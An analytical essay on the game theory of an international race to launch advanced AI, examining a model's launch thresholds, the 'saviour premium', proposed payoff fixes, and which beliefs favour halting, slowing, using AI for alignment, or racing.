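In an invented example, the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and π is 50%, V is 8, D is 10 and I is 1. The thresholds are 2 and 12, so V is inside the region. Launching first is worth −2, letting the rival launch is worth −5, and if neither launches, both get 0. If both waited another seven years, π would be 75% and launching first would be worth +2.5. Yet each launches now because it fears the other will. If D were 100 instead of 10, the upper threshold would rise to 102 but the lower one would stay at 2, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without making either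 side more reluctant to launch before the other.

This result depends heavily on what each country expects if it waits. Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that if one country doesn't launch, the other will. If the rival instead launches with probability r, and otherwise nobody launches yet, then waiting in the example is worth −5r, and launching at −2 is better only if r is above 40%. The size of the catastrophe now matters too. With a D of 100, launching is worth −47 and waiting −50r, so a country should launch only if it is more than 94% sure that its rival will. Tan's result holds if the rival is certain to launch, but if both sides have even a small doubt about that, a large enough potential catastrophe will deter them.

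A RAND study models countries that haven't yet decided whether to race, and finds that they can cooperate stably when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this finding, but his own model applies once the race is under way. In response to arguments like Tan's, *Against racing to AGI* says that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. In 2025, the paper cited low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries as signs that a real race had not begun. Trump's response to Amodei makes this less reassuring, although a slogan about winning is weaker evidence of a race than a large state programme would be.

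Matters get worse when a country believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%, then in the example with a D of 10, its threshold for launching falls from 2 to 0. It would launch for no prize, just to stop the rival from launching. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the countries most afraid of a catastrophe may be the quickest to launch. If the belief is true and the rival is about to launch, going first reduces the risk. But both countries can believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must then be wrong.

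Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. Events in the summer of 2026 are a partial counterexample, because the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some training and helped persuade Amodei to argue for a slower pace. This doesn't refute the model, because the pauses were short and no company was about to launch the kind of system Tan describes.

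Tan recommends changing the payoffs directly. In the example, the countries would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser were guaranteed about 45% of the value. Another option is to make the leader deposit money that it forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that a penalty for misalignment would have to be twice D, which he admits nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global. Smaller deposits and shares would still help. Better monitoring is useful while both countries are far from launching, but near the end it could cause a panic, because a country that sees it is about to lose has a reason to launch whatever it has.

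### Which beliefs favour which strategy

People can agree about almost everything technical and still choose different strategies, because each one needs a particular combination of beliefs.

| Strategy | Timing | Difficulty of alignment | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt worldwide | There is time to negotiate a treaty | A few extra years would not be enough | Every major power would join and could check on the others |
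| Slow down near the frontier | Dangerous systems are close, and current models are informative | One or two extra years would make a real difference | The leaders are few and can verify a shared limit |
| Use AI for alignment | AI is useful for a long time before it is too dangerous to use | People can detect and measure most failures | Competition leaves time to check the work |
| Race to lead | Somebody will launch soon in any case | Careful developers succeed and careless ones often fail | They are less careful and almost certain to launch |

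Racing to make advanced AI safer helps most when a careful developer is much more likely than a careless one to align it. A pessimist who puts their chances at 2% and 1% would gain very little from winning the race, and should put nearly all their effort into a halt, even one that probably won't happen. For an optimist who puts both chances at about 95%, it hardly matters for alignment who wins, though it may matter a lot for who holds power afterwards.

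Slowing AI development and using AI for alignment research complement each other. Slower development gives people time to check the research AI produces, and AI help means more research gets done in each month of delay. On present evidence this combination looks the most promising, because developers have already shown they can pause for weeks and AI can already repair some known failures. It would still fail if nobody could measure the important failures. In that case the extra months would be too few, and developers would need some way to turn the slowdown into a halt.
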